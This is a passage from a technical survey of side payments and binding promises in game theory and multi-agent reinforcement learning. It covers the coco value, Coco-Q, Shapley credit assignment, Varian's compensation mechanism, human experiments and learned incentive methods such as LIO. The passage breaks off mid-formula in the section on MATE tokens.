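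A neighbour might also carry out a threat if they had committed to it in advance. The first neighbour could publicly instruct a gardener to water the lawn only if the second pays 4, which would leave the first with 5 and the second with 1. Kalai and Kalai see the coco value as a balance between such competing commitments. They also point out that earlier theories by John Nash, Howard Raiffa, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten all lead to the same division when players can pay each other.

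The first objection is that the rule gives agents an incentive to acquire harmful options. If the ability to harm B by 100 at no cost is worth 50 to A, A would spend up to 50 to get it, even if it never used it. Kalai and Kalai concede that the rule can seem unnatural. They say that if one neighbour owns a lawn and another merely enjoys looking at it, it may be unfair to charge for the view.

An alternative rule divides only the players' gain over what they would get without an agreement. A would then get nothing for refraining from harm. But this rule restores the incentive to break one's own sprinkler, and it is ambiguous when the game without an agreement has several Nash equilibria. A designer can reduce the problem by fixing the list of actions that count before the agents can add to it, and by excluding actions whose only purpose is to cause harm.

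### Learning the coco value in a Markov game

Ordinary Q-learning, a value-based method, takes the value of the next state to be the largest estimate for any action there. With two players, a maximum over one player's actions is not enough, because the result also depends on the other's choice. Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013), in *Coco-Q*, therefore replace the maximum with the coco value of the next state. For the first player, the update is

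Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) ← (1 − α) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) + α [r₁ + γ coco₁(s′)]

where s is the current state, a₁ and a₂ are the two actions, r₁ is the first player's reward, s′ is the next state and α is the learning rate. To find coco₁(s′), the learner treats both players' current estimates for s′ as the payoff tables A and B of a one-round game. It updates Q₂ in the same way, with r₂ and coco₂(s′).

Suppose the row player can pay 2 to open a gate to the game with coco value (5.5, 4.5). With γ = 0.9, opening the gate is worth −2 + 4.95 = 2.95 to the row player and 4.05 to the column player. If the gate stays shut, both get 0. The largest total is 7, and the row player can guarantee 0 in the competitive part by leaving the gate shut, so the coco value of the first state is (3.5, 3.5). The column player pays the row player 0.55 when the gate opens and 5.5 in the next round. The row player would have opened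 the gate without the 0.55, so that payment is another reward for a threat, in this case the threat to leave the gate shut.

Earlier methods replaced the maximum with the value of an equilibrium of the next state. When the lawn works for both neighbours, their game has two equilibria in which one waters and the other doesn't, worth 5 and 1 or 1 and 5. In a third equilibrium, each waters with probability 1/6 and expects 0.83. The same next state can therefore be worth 5, 1 or 0.83 to the same player, and two learners that assume different equilibria will learn inconsistent values. The coco value is always 3 each, because it is calculated from the largest total and the minimax value, both of which are unique even though several pairs of actions may reach the largest total.

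Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that equilibrium-based learning converges if the games that arise during training meet certain restrictions. Both grid games in their experiments broke these restrictions. Learning still converged consistently in the first, which had a single set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which had three. A later variant, Correlated-Q, is easier to compute but has similar convergence problems, according to *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023).

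Sodomka and colleagues prove that Coco-Q converges. This follows from the sum and difference of the two players' estimates, Q₁ and Q₂. The sum Q₁ + Q₂ follows ordinary Q-learning, as if one agent chose both actions to maximise the total reward. The difference Q₁ − Q₂ follows minimax-Q, a method for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both methods converge if the learners keep trying every pair of actions in every state and lower the learning rate appropriately. The argument requires both players to have the same discount factor, since otherwise the updates to the sum and the difference depend on each other.

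The experiments compare Coco-Q's strategies with those of existing multi-agent Q-learning algorithms in small two-player grid games. They illustrate how side payments change what the players learn to do, but they don't test whether the method works in large games. Coco-Q also assumes players are bound to the resulting actions and payments.

### More than two players

Kalai and Kalai's formula applies only to two players because the competitive part needs two opposing sides. With three players, one can still subtract the average payoff from each player's payoff, but the resulting game has no minimax value. Harsanyi avoided this problem in 1963 by setting each coalition against all the other players. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation* uses the transferable-utility version of his solution, the Harsanyi–Shapley value.

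For each coalition S, let D(S) be the minimax value of a contest in which S maximises its own total payoff minus the other players' total. We find a player's value by averaging D(S) over the coalitions of each size that contain the player, then averaging the results over all sizes. With two players, this gives the coco value.

In the voting game, the other two voters can choose y against voter 1, getting 15 while voter 1 gets nothing, so D is −15 for voter 1 alone. D is 20 and 15 for the two pairs that include voter 1, an average of 17.5, and 20 for all three voters. Voter 1 therefore gets (−15 + 17.5 + 20)/3 = 7.5. The full division is (7.5, 7.5, 5). It is the same as the Shapley value because a majority in this game loses nothing by choosing the alternative that is worst for the remaining voter.

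*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation* extends this value to Markov games in two ways. One of them can be computed with a generalised form of Q-learning, which the paper tests on grid games with three or more players. However, the number of contests between a coalition and everyone else grows quickly with the number of agents, reaching 511 for ten agents.

### Dividing credit within a team

Reinforcement learning researchers also use the Shapley value for a different problem, which is that an agent can't easily tell whether its own action helped when the whole team receives a single shared reward. Suppose two agents push a box and earn the team 10, while a third stands idle. If every agent receives 10, the idle one is rewarded for standing still. The Shapley value gives the two that pushed 5 each and the idle one 0, so each agent's reward reflects its own contribution.

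In *Shapley Q-value* (2020), Wang, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to estimate how much an agent's action contributes to a given coalition. They average the estimates over randomly drawn coalitions and use the result to update that agent's policy. Their tests included a traffic junction and a game in which a team of predators chases prey. In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Li, Kuang and colleagues also sample coalitions to limit the computation, and test their method on battles in the video game StarCraft II.

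Wang and colleagues then applied the idea to Q-learning in *SHAQ* (2022), where each agent learns its own share of the team's value. Training adjusts the shares so that their sum matches the team's reward plus the discounted sum of the agents' best shares in the next state, with a correction for agents that did not take their best action. They tested it on a predator game and on StarCraft battles. Both of their methods rely on the theory of convex games, in which an agent adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one. In these games the Shapley value always lies in the core.

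These shares are training signals rather than payments. The agents have no rewards of their own, and they cannot refuse a share or leave the team. A selfish agent has its own reward, so a payment has to outweigh what it could gain by behaving differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation already gives the players their Shapley value of (2, 2) without any payment, yet each still gains by defecting.

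Crediting agents only for the actions they took can also give a selfish agent the wrong incentive. Suppose agent 1 can earn 6 by working alone, which leaves agent 2 with nothing, or the two can earn 10 together. If agent 1 works alone, its credit is 6. If it joins agent 2, each gets a credit of 5, because neither agent's action would have earned anything without the other's. If agent 1 maximises its own credit, it will work alone, and the total will fall from 10 to 6. The Shapley value of the whole game also counts what agent 1 could have earned alone, and gives it 6 + (10 − 6)/2 = 8. If agent 1 is paid 8 and agent 2 is paid 2 only when they work together, agent 1 does better by joining.

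## Letting players promise payments before they act

A payment that depends on an agent's actions can turn a division into an incentive, but someone has to offer the payment and honor it. The players can do this themselves if they can make binding promises before the game starts.

In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose each player promises to pay the other 1.1 for cooperating.

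| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.1, 1.9 |
| **A defects** | 1.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Each player now gains 0.1 by cooperating, whatever the other does. When both cooperate, each pays 1.1 and receives 1.1, so the payments cancel.

Unequal promises divide the payoff unequally. If A promises 1.1 and B promises 1.6, mutual cooperation gives A 2 − 1.1 + 1.6 = 2.5 and B 1.5, and cooperating is still dominant for both. A designer can therefore choose the division by setting one promise just above 1 and making the other larger by the amount to be transferred. Players who choose their own promises have different aims from the designer's, and B would rather promise less than 1.6.

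### The Coase theorem

The economist Ronald Coase gave an example in 1960 of how people can pay one another to avoid harm. Suppose a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land and damage the crops, which is worth 40 to the rancher and costs the farmer 60. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer can pay the rancher 50 to keep them in, and each gains 10. If the law forbids it, the rancher would have to offer at least 60 for permission, which is more than the 40 the straying is worth. The cattle stay in either way, and the law affects only whether the farmer pays.

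Economists call this result the Coase theorem. It assumes that property rights are clear, that bargaining costs nothing and that both sides have the same information. It also relies on transferable utility, because if the farmer's willingness to pay depended on wealth, a farmer without legal protection might be too poor to outbid the rancher.

Jackson and Wilkie (2000) give the general reasoning in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*. If an action lowers one agent's payoff by y and raises another's by a larger amount x, a payment between y and x from the second agent to the first gives both a reason to agree. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so a payment between 1 and 2 should work. But in the dilemma both players have to change their behaviour, not just one as with the rancher in Coase's example, and each can use promises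 to influence the other.

### Varian's compensation mechanism

In 1994, Hal Varian turned this kind of bargaining into a game with fixed rules, which he called the compensation mechanism. Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, describe its two stages for a Prisoner's Dilemma:

1. Both players choose at the same time how much they will pay the other for cooperating. The amount cannot be negative, and the promise is binding.
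2. Both players see the two promises and then choose at the same time whether to cooperate.

The players set the payments themselves, without a regulator, but something has to enforce them. Charness and colleagues compare the mechanism to construction and property deals, in which the parties deposit money with a neutral third party, who holds it until the work is done.

We can predict the promises by working backwards from the second stage. In the dilemma above, a player cooperates if the other has promised at least 1, the gain from defecting. A player who has promised 1.1 could pay less by promising 1.05. The same is true of any promise above 1, so in equilibrium each player promises exactly 1. Both are then indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and mutual cooperation is a subgame perfect equilibrium only if indifferent players cooperate.

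The equilibrium is less delicate when cooperating with a defector costs more than defecting on a cooperator gains. Charness and colleagues used a game of this kind in their experiments:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 40, 52 | 8, 60 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 52, 8 | 28, 24 |

Player 1 gains 12 by defecting on a cooperator and loses 20 by cooperating with a defector. Player 2 gains 8 and loses 16 in the same situations. Conditions that Cheng-Zhong Qin derived in 2002 imply that, in equilibrium, player 2 can promise anything from 12 to 20 and player 1 anything from 8 to 16. If player 1 promises 12 and player 2 promises 16, mutual cooperation gives them 44 and 48, and neither gains by defecting alone. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the second stage, because a player who cooperated alone would lose 4.

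Player 1 cannot safely cut the promise below 12 if player 2 plans to defect in response, because both players might then defect. But the players would not settle for mutual defection from the start, because player 2 could promise 21, which makes cooperating dominant for player 1. Player 2 would then get at least 60 − 21 = 39 instead of 24.

The promises also determine how the players divide the total payoff, and this division may differ from the one a designer would choose. Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners’ Dilemma*, tested the mechanism on a game in which mutual cooperation gives the players 6 and 7 and mutual defection gives them 3 and 4. Player 1 gets 9 by defecting alone and player 2 gets 11, while the cooperator gets 0. Player 1 has to promise 4 to offset what player 2 would gain by defecting on a cooperator, and player 2 has to promise 3 for the same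 reason. After these payments, mutual cooperation gives them 5 and 8, while the coco value of the game is 6 and 7.

### When promises can depend on both players' actions

Players in Varian's mechanism can reward only the other player's cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie let each player promise any payments, including payments that depend on what both players do. Everyone sees the promises, and a court can enforce them at no cost. Allowing this wider range of promises can make cooperation impossible to sustain.

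Jackson and Wilkie's example is a public good, such as a shared road. Each of two players can contribute one unit at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3.

| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Player 1 does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player promises the other 2 for contributing. Under Varian's rules, both can then contribute in equilibrium and get 2 each. Under Jackson and Wilkie's rules, player 1 can do better by making these promises instead:

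- Player 1 will return anything that player 2's promise brings.
- If both contribute, player 1 will also pay player 2 2.1.
- If only player 2 contributes, player 1 will pay player 2 1.1.

The first promise cancels player 2's, and the other two change the game to this:

| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 contributes** | −0.1, 4.1 | −1, 4 |
| **Player 1 does not** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

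Contributing is now dominant for player 2 and not contributing is dominant for player 1, so player 2 contributes alone. Player 1 gets 2.9 instead of 2, and their total payoff falls from 4 to 3.

This works whatever player 2 has promised, because player 1 can always promise to return the payment. Player 2 can do the same to player 1. An agreement would therefore have to give each player at least 2.9, but mutual contribution yields only 4 in total. No pair of promises can support mutual contribution, even though bargaining is free and nobody can break a promise.

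The result does not hold for every Prisoner's Dilemma. Player 1 profits because free-riding on a contributor gains 2, while player 2 needs only slightly more than 1 to contribute alone. In the dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 3, both figures are 1, so the same deviation would bring A only 3 − 1.1 = 1.9. If B has promised to pay 1 for A's cooperation, no other promise helps A either. By defecting, B can get at least 2 if A cooperates and at least 1 if A defects. The pair's total is at most 4 in the first case and 3 in the second, so A never gets more than 2.

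Unrestricted promises can also worsen the outcome of a game that already has an efficient equilibrium. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) show this in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each loses 10. If only player 1 swerves, the payoffs are 1 and 2, and if only player 2 swerves, they are 2 and 0.

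The highest total payoff is 3, which the players reach in the equilibrium where player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. But player 1 can promise player 2 a payment of 20 for that outcome. Player 1 would then get −19 by swerving when player 2 goes straight, so going straight becomes dominant for player 1, and player 2's best response is to swerve. Player 1 never has to pay the 20 and gets 2 instead of 1, but the total falls to 2.

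### Why Varian's mechanism avoids the problem

In both examples, player 1's promise depends on player 1's own action. Varian excludes such promises. Under his rules, if player 2 contributes, player 1 owes the promised amount whether or not player 1 has contributed too. The promise lowers both of player 1's possible payoffs equally, so it cannot change which is larger.

Player 1's choice therefore depends on player 2's promise, which player 1 cannot return. If player 2 promises 2.1 for contributing, player 1 gains at least 0.1 by contributing, whatever player 1 has promised.

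A designer who relies on this has to prevent the players from making richer contracts on the side. Jackson and Wilkie note that earlier research on matching donations found efficient outcomes because it limited what people could promise, and that people would gain by exceeding those limits. They expect institutions such as restrictions on side contracts to emerge in games where free contracting fails.

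In both models, players make their promises simultaneously, so player 2 cannot withdraw a promise after seeing player 1's offer. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that when two players take turns making binding offers, the equilibria are more efficient, in a particular sense, than when they make offers simultaneously.

Jackson and Wilkie's results are closer to Coase's when there are three or more players. A player can return a payment from someone else but cannot cancel a payment between two others.

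### Letting players refuse a promise

Player 1's deviation in the public good game also fails if player 2 can refuse promises after seeing them. Suppose player 2 refuses all of player 1's promises, but its own promise of 2 remains in force. Player 2 then does best by not contributing. Player 1 still contributes, because doing so earns it −1 + 2 = 1 instead of 0, and player 2 gets 4 − 2 = 2. Player 2 can therefore secure 2 by refusing. Since the total never exceeds 4, player 1 cannot get more than 2 with any promise.

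Geffner and colleagues consider a stronger veto, in which the players vote after making their promises and a single vote against cancels every promise. In their example, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 0, and if they choose differently, each gets −2. If both choose B, one player gets 10 and the other gets −3.

Without promises, player 2 always chooses A, so the players miss the best total of 7. If player 1 could set the payment alone, a promise of 1 for choosing B together would be enough to stop player 2 from switching back to A. That would leave player 2 with −2, which is worse for player 2 than having no promises. With the vote, the players can plan for player 1 to promise 6, which leaves them with 4 and 3. If player 1 promises anything else, both vote to cancel and then choose A.

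The vote lets players reach any division of the largest total that gives everyone more than some equilibrium of the original game does. But the threat to cancel may not be convincing. If player 1 promised 4 instead of 6, choosing B together would give the players 6 and 1, and both would prefer this to cancelling. It is still an equilibrium for both to vote to cancel, because one vote is enough to cancel the promise and neither player can save it alone. If they could talk before voting, they would have reason to accept it together. Geffner and colleagues raise a different objection, that players usually cannot cancel one another's binding contracts.

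### Making promises in small steps

Geffner and colleagues' main proposal limits the size of promises instead. The players make them over several rounds:

1. Each player adds promises to pay other players or to destroy some of their own money, depending on the outcome of the game. The amount a player adds for any one outcome cannot exceed a small cap.
2. Everyone sees the new promises, which remain in force.
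3. The players vote on whether to hold another round. If anyone votes against, they play the game with the promises made so far.

In the game with actions A and B, suppose the cap is 1. In each of six rounds, player 1 promises another 1 for choosing B together, which gradually changes the payoffs from (10, −3) to (4, 3). If either player departs from this plan, the promises stop and both players choose A. Choosing A together remains an equilibrium because a player who switched from A to B alone would lose 2, more than one round of promises can make up. A player who departs from the plan therefore ends up with 0.

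Small steps also make cooperation possible in the public good game. With a cap of 0.25, player 1 can no longer promise 1.1 at once, but each player can promise, in every round, to destroy another 0.25 of their own money if they are the only one who doesn't contribute. After eight rounds, a lone free-rider would get 4 − 2 = 2, the same as by contributing, so mutual contribution is an equilibrium. Until then, anyone who contributes alone loses 1, so no single round of promises can remove the equilibrium in which neither contributes. The players can punish anyone who breaks the plan by playing that equilibrium. If they keep to the plan, nobody destroys any money.

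Geffner and colleagues prove a general version for finite games with any number of players. They start from a non-degenerate equilibrium of the original game, roughly one that small changes in the payoffs cannot eliminate. Any division of the largest total payoff that gives every player more than this equilibrium does can result from a subgame perfect equilibrium if the cap is small enough.

The method can fail if players are indifferent about leaving the original equilibrium. In an example from Geffner and colleagues, both players get 5 in equilibrium, but each could switch to another action without lowering their own payoff. Player 1 can then destroy the equilibrium in the first round, however small the cap, and steer play to an outcome where player 1 gets 9 and player 2 gets 2, although another outcome would have given them 6 each.

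The theorem shows that the right promises exist, but not that players will find them. Many divisions of the gain qualify, and each player prefers a different one. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal split. They also point out that any player can end the process after the first round, when the promises have changed little. This limits how much worse a bad equilibrium can be than the original game.

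### Promises about a joint decision

In *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, Kavner (2026) studies agents who make a single decision together, such as how to route a fleet of vehicles. They first promise one another payments that depend only on which alternative wins. They then vote under a consensus rule, where an alternative wins only if every agent ranks it first. Otherwise, the group gets a fixed default. In Kavner's example, five agents can replace the default with an alternative with higher total welfare.

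| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Alternative | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Promised payments | +2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| Alternative after payments | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

Agent 5 compensates the three agents who would lose, so nobody has a reason to vote against the alternative.

Kavner applies a version of Aumann's strong equilibrium, in which no group can profit by changing what its members promise and how they vote. Everyone else votes truthfully given the new payments, and a group profits if one member does better and none does worse. Kavner also requires that agents who take part do at least as well as they would without any promises. Under the consensus rule, an outcome that meets this requirement is stable exactly when two further conditions hold:

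- The chosen alternative has the largest total, and after the payments no agent prefers another.
- No group can profit by reducing someone's payment while keeping that agent's vote.

Kavner proves that such an equilibrium always exists and gives a method for finding one. The method starts from the default and works through the alternatives with larger totals, from smallest to largest. At each step, agents who would gain compensate those who would lose. The running time is proportional to the number of agents times the number of alternatives.

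The consensus rule avoids the instability of Kaneko and Wooders's majority vote, where any two voters could make a deal at the third's expense. If y is the default, voters 1 and 2 can get x only by paying voter 3 the 15 that voter 3 would get from y, which leaves them 5 to share. For other voting rules, Kavner proves that any stable outcome must still have the largest total, but does not prove that a stable outcome exists.

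The second condition favours the agent who pays. In the example, agent 5 keeps the whole gain of 4. If agent 5 had promised 3 to agent 1 instead of 2, it could withdraw the extra 1, and agent 1 would still have no reason to vote for the default. Kavner concedes that real agents might refuse to take part unless they got a larger share.

The model also leaves out the temptation to defect, because the group carries out whichever alternative wins the vote. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents would have to vote on complete plans, such as "both cooperate", and something would have to enforce the winning plan. The number of plans also grows quickly with the number of agents, and twenty agents with two actions each have more than a million.

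### Experiments with people

Andreoni and Varian were the first to test the compensation mechanism on people playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation rose from 26% without promises to 50% with them. They found some evidence that people's tastes for cooperation and equity may have affected the results. In their game, the equilibrium promises require the player with the lower payoff to make a net payment to the other.

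Charness and colleagues ran nine sessions of 16 people each (144 people) at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each person played one of three games for 25 rounds, with a partner drawn at random each round from a group of four. For each game, two sessions allowed promises and one did not. In the payoffs below, player 1's is listed first.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
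| Both cooperate | 40, 52 | 32, 52 | 44, 36 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 8, 60 | 4, 60 | 8, 44 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 52, 8 | 40, 8 | 52, 0 |
| Both defect | 28, 24 | 20, 24 | 32, 28 |
| Cooperation without promises | 15.8% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Cooperation with promises | 53.9% | 68.1% | 42.9% |

People cooperated three to four times as often when they could make promises. The rate was lowest in game 3, where mutual cooperation raises the total by only 20, compared with 40 in the other two games.

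About 68% of promise pairs were large enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the second stage. People cooperated least when the promises were too small for this. The cooperation rate was 10 to 25 percentage points higher when at least one promise only just covered the gain from defecting, and it rose by another 18 to 38 points when both promises more than covered that gain. Charness and colleagues compare a promise that only just covers the gain to an offer of nothing in a bargaining game, which people can reject at no cost to punish a selfish partner. A designer should therefore allow a margin above the minimum the theory requires.

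Whether a person cooperated depended on how much the other player had promised to pay, but the person's own promise had no detectable effect. This fits Varian's mechanism, in which a player's own promise doesn't change what that player gains by cooperating.

Equal promises also seemed to help. Among the pairs of promises consistent with a cooperative equilibrium in game 1, equal pairs led to mutual cooperation 77% of the time, though there were only 22 of them. The rate was 52% for pairs that brought the players' final payoffs closer together and 40% for pairs that moved them further apart.

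The participants were not typical, because Charness and colleagues sought students who had high grades or studied mathematics or science. The experiments also don't show how people would use Jackson and Wilkie's unrestricted promises. Even if the rules had allowed such promises, player 1 in game 1 could have got at most 52 − 16 = 36 by defecting and paying player 2 to cooperate, less than the 40 from mutual cooperation with no net payment. Agreements on payments also help language-model agents cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that these agents defect in the plain game but cooperate most under contracts and mediation.

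Cooperation between the players can harm people outside the game. Firms that compete on how much they produce face a similar dilemma, and if they cooperate by producing less, their customers pay more. Charness and colleagues therefore warn that such side contracts should stay illegal.

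## Letting reinforcement learners pay one another

The promises in the previous section work because players can calculate what a payment is worth before they act. Simple reinforcement learners don't do this. They respond to a payment only after receiving it often enough to change their policies, so payments between learners have to affect them through training.

### Why independent learners drift to defection

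In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let p be the probability that A cooperates and q the probability that B does. Averaging over the four cells of the table gives B an expected payoff of

1 + 2p − q

and A an expected payoff of 1 + 2q − p. An independent learner adjusts only its own probability. A policy-gradient method changes that probability in proportion to its effect on the learner's own payoff, so it lowers q at the same rate whatever A does, and lowers p in the same way.

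In larger games, the drift can depend on group size. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained learners on Commons Harvest, a game in which agents pick apples from several patches. Apples grow back faster when more of them are left, and an empty patch never recovers. The researchers started with one agent and gradually added the others. Groups of two to four preserved the patches in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven stripped them. An agent keeps every apple it picks but bears only its share of the lost regrowth, and that share shrinks as the group grows.

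Suppose A now pays B an amount c for cooperating and d for defecting. This adds cq + d(1 − q) to B's payoff, so raising q changes the payoff at the rate c − d − 1. B learns to cooperate if c exceeds d by more than 1, the same threshold as for a promise.

But A also has to learn to pay. Paying lowers A's reward immediately and benefits A only after B has changed its policy. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that this change usually takes many episodes, whereas standard reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. A learner that treats payment like any other action therefore registers mostly the reward it gives up.

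### Gifting

Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup introduced gifting in 2020. Along with its usual action, each agent chooses whether to give some reward to the others. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied a version in which the gift comes out of the giver's own reward. If agent i gives gᵢ, its payoff changes by

−gᵢ + Σ gⱼ / (N − 1)

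where N is the number of agents and the sum is over all the others. Each gift goes in equal parts to the other agents, so the payments are budget-balanced.

In a single round, the others have already chosen their actions when the gift arrives, so the giver gets nothing in return. Wang and colleagues prove that any action with a gift is worse for the giver than the same action without one. Gifting therefore creates no new equilibrium in which agents play fixed actions, and it can't stabilise cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once.

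Payments between learners can still affect which equilibrium they reach when a game has several. In the Stag Hunt, two players each choose to hunt or forage. They get 2 each if both hunt, and a forager always gets 1. A player who hunts alone gets −2, −6 or −10, depending on the version. Hunting together and foraging together are both equilibria. In the −6 version, hunting is better only if the other player hunts with a probability above 7/8, so learners that start by choosing at random usually settle on foraging.

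Wang and colleagues ran each version 1,024 times with and without the option of giving 10. The table shows how often the agents learned to hunt together.

| Payoff for hunting alone | Setting | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Two players | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | Two players | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | Two players | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| −6 | Three players | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| −6 | Four players | 5.1% | 7.4% |
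| −6 | Two players, ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most when the penalty for hunting alone was largest, but even then about four in five runs ended in foraging. In the −2 version, gifts did slight harm, perhaps because the extra actions made exploration harder.

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts reducing the risk of hunting. In a single round, however, the gift is unconditional, so it doesn't change which action is better. Their mathematical model of the learning process allows another explanation. An agent that sometimes gives has a lower average payoff, which makes both of its actions without a gift look better than average. The learning rule raises the probability of both, but more for the action the agent already prefers. A slight early preference for hunting may therefore grow before the losses from hunting alone can reverse it.

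In repeated play, a gift can depend on what the recipient did in the last round, so it can act as an incentive. Wang and colleagues ran only a preliminary test of this, using the ten-round game.

Agents can also give rewards from a separate budget, an option that Yang and colleagues attribute to Lupu and Precup. If the budget has no other use, a gift adds to the recipient's reward without reducing the giver's. In a single round, the giver therefore has no incentive either to give or to withhold. According to Yang and colleagues, Lupu and Precup found that gifting can improve cooperation during certain phases of training.

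### Learning what to pay

Yang and colleagues' own method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), separates paying from acting. Besides its policy, each agent has an incentive function, a neural network that takes in the agent's observation and the others' actions. Its output is a payment to each of the others, between zero and a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Each receives its reward from the game plus whatever the others pay it.
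2. Each agent updates its policy with an ordinary policy-gradient step.
3. The agents play another episode with the new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own game reward in the second episode, minus a weighted cost for the payments it made in the first.

In the fourth step, the giver differentiates through the receiver's learning step. Let η stand for the parameters of the giver's incentive function, θⱼ for receiver j's policy parameters after the update, and J for the giver's return in the second episode. By the chain rule,

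∂J/∂η = Σ (∂θⱼ/∂η) × (∂J/∂θⱼ)

where the sum is over the receivers. The first factor measures how the payment altered the receiver's update, and the second measures how the altered policy affects the giver.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B's update with learning rate a is

q′ = q + a(c − d − 1)

and A's payoff rises by 2 for each unit of q′. Raising c therefore benefits A at the rate 2a, and raising d harms it at the same rate. A keeps increasing the payment for cooperation and reducing the payment for defection until they differ by more than 1, and B then starts to cooperate more. B's incentive function changes in the same way. Yang and colleagues use these updates to prove that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation.

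Cooperation may get worse before it improves. Suppose a is 0.1 and q, c and d start at 0.5. After each of B's updates, A raises c by 0.1 and lowers d by 0.1, but never lowers d below zero. B's probability of cooperating falls to 0.2 over the first five updates and does not start to rise until the seventh.

The proof leaves out the cost of paying. LIO payments add reward, because the receiver's reward rises and nothing is subtracted from the reward that trains the giver's policy. The cost counts only when the giver updates its incentive function, where it is weighted by α. At the start of the example, raising c benefits A at the rate 2a = 0.2 and costs it αq = 0.5α. A therefore raises c only if α is below 0.4, and would lower c if the payment counted in full. With a learning rate of 0.001, α would have to be below 0.004 for A to raise c.

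Yang and colleagues had the same difficulty in practice. When the weight was too large, payments fell to zero before the recipients had learned anything from them. Weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they set the weight to zero, so that experiment doesn't test whether agents would pay at their own expense.

### What LIO agents learned

Each payoff in Yang and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma is 3 lower than the one used here. Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to the total for mutual cooperation, which is −2 in their game and 4 here. When a LIO agent played against a plain policy-gradient learner, it paid the learner to cooperate but defected itself, because the learner could not pay it and so gave it no reason to cooperate. The total was close to −3, which corresponds to 3 here.

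The second test was the Escape Room, where an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door that opens only while enough other agents pull a lever. An agent loses 1 by moving to the lever. The best possible total is 9 with two agents, and 8 with three agents when two have to pull. LIO agents came close to both totals. Plain learners either stayed where they were or went straight to the door, and their total was zero or negative. Learners that could give reward as an ordinary action solved the game in some runs and failed in others.

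In another version, only one agent can use the door and only the other can pull the lever. A LIO agent at the door and a plain learner at the lever again came close to 9. LOLA, an earlier method in which an agent accounts for the other's next learning step, succeeded in 2 of 20 runs. The plain learner paired with LIO finished with an average reward below zero even after the payments. Cooperation lasted partly because this learner had formed the habit of pulling and explored less, so it kept pulling even when the payment no longer covered the cost of 1.

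The hardest test was Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, and each apple is worth 1 to the agent that picks it. On small maps with two LIO agents, one specialised in cleaning, while the other picked almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Over five runs, the pair collected more reward than plain learners, learners that could give gifts, and agents programmed to dislike inequality, and approached the score of a pair trained centrally to maximise total reward.

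Yang and colleagues also paired the apple picker with scripted partners at several points during training. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, it paid significantly more to a partner that cleared waste than to one that fired its cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes, it also paid for misses. By then its real partner hardly ever missed, so the incentive function may have stopped distinguishing misses from successful cleaning.

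An agent using LIO has to know or estimate how the others learn. Yang and colleagues tested a version that models each partner from its observed actions, and this version solved the Escape Room more slowly. LIO also assumes that recipients cannot refuse a payment.

### Tokens and rewards that change scale

Thomy Phan and colleagues avoid learning the size of the payment in Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), where agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, give the condition for cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, T from defecting alone and S from cooperating alone. The token must satisfy

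x ≥ P − S and x ≥ (T − R)/3

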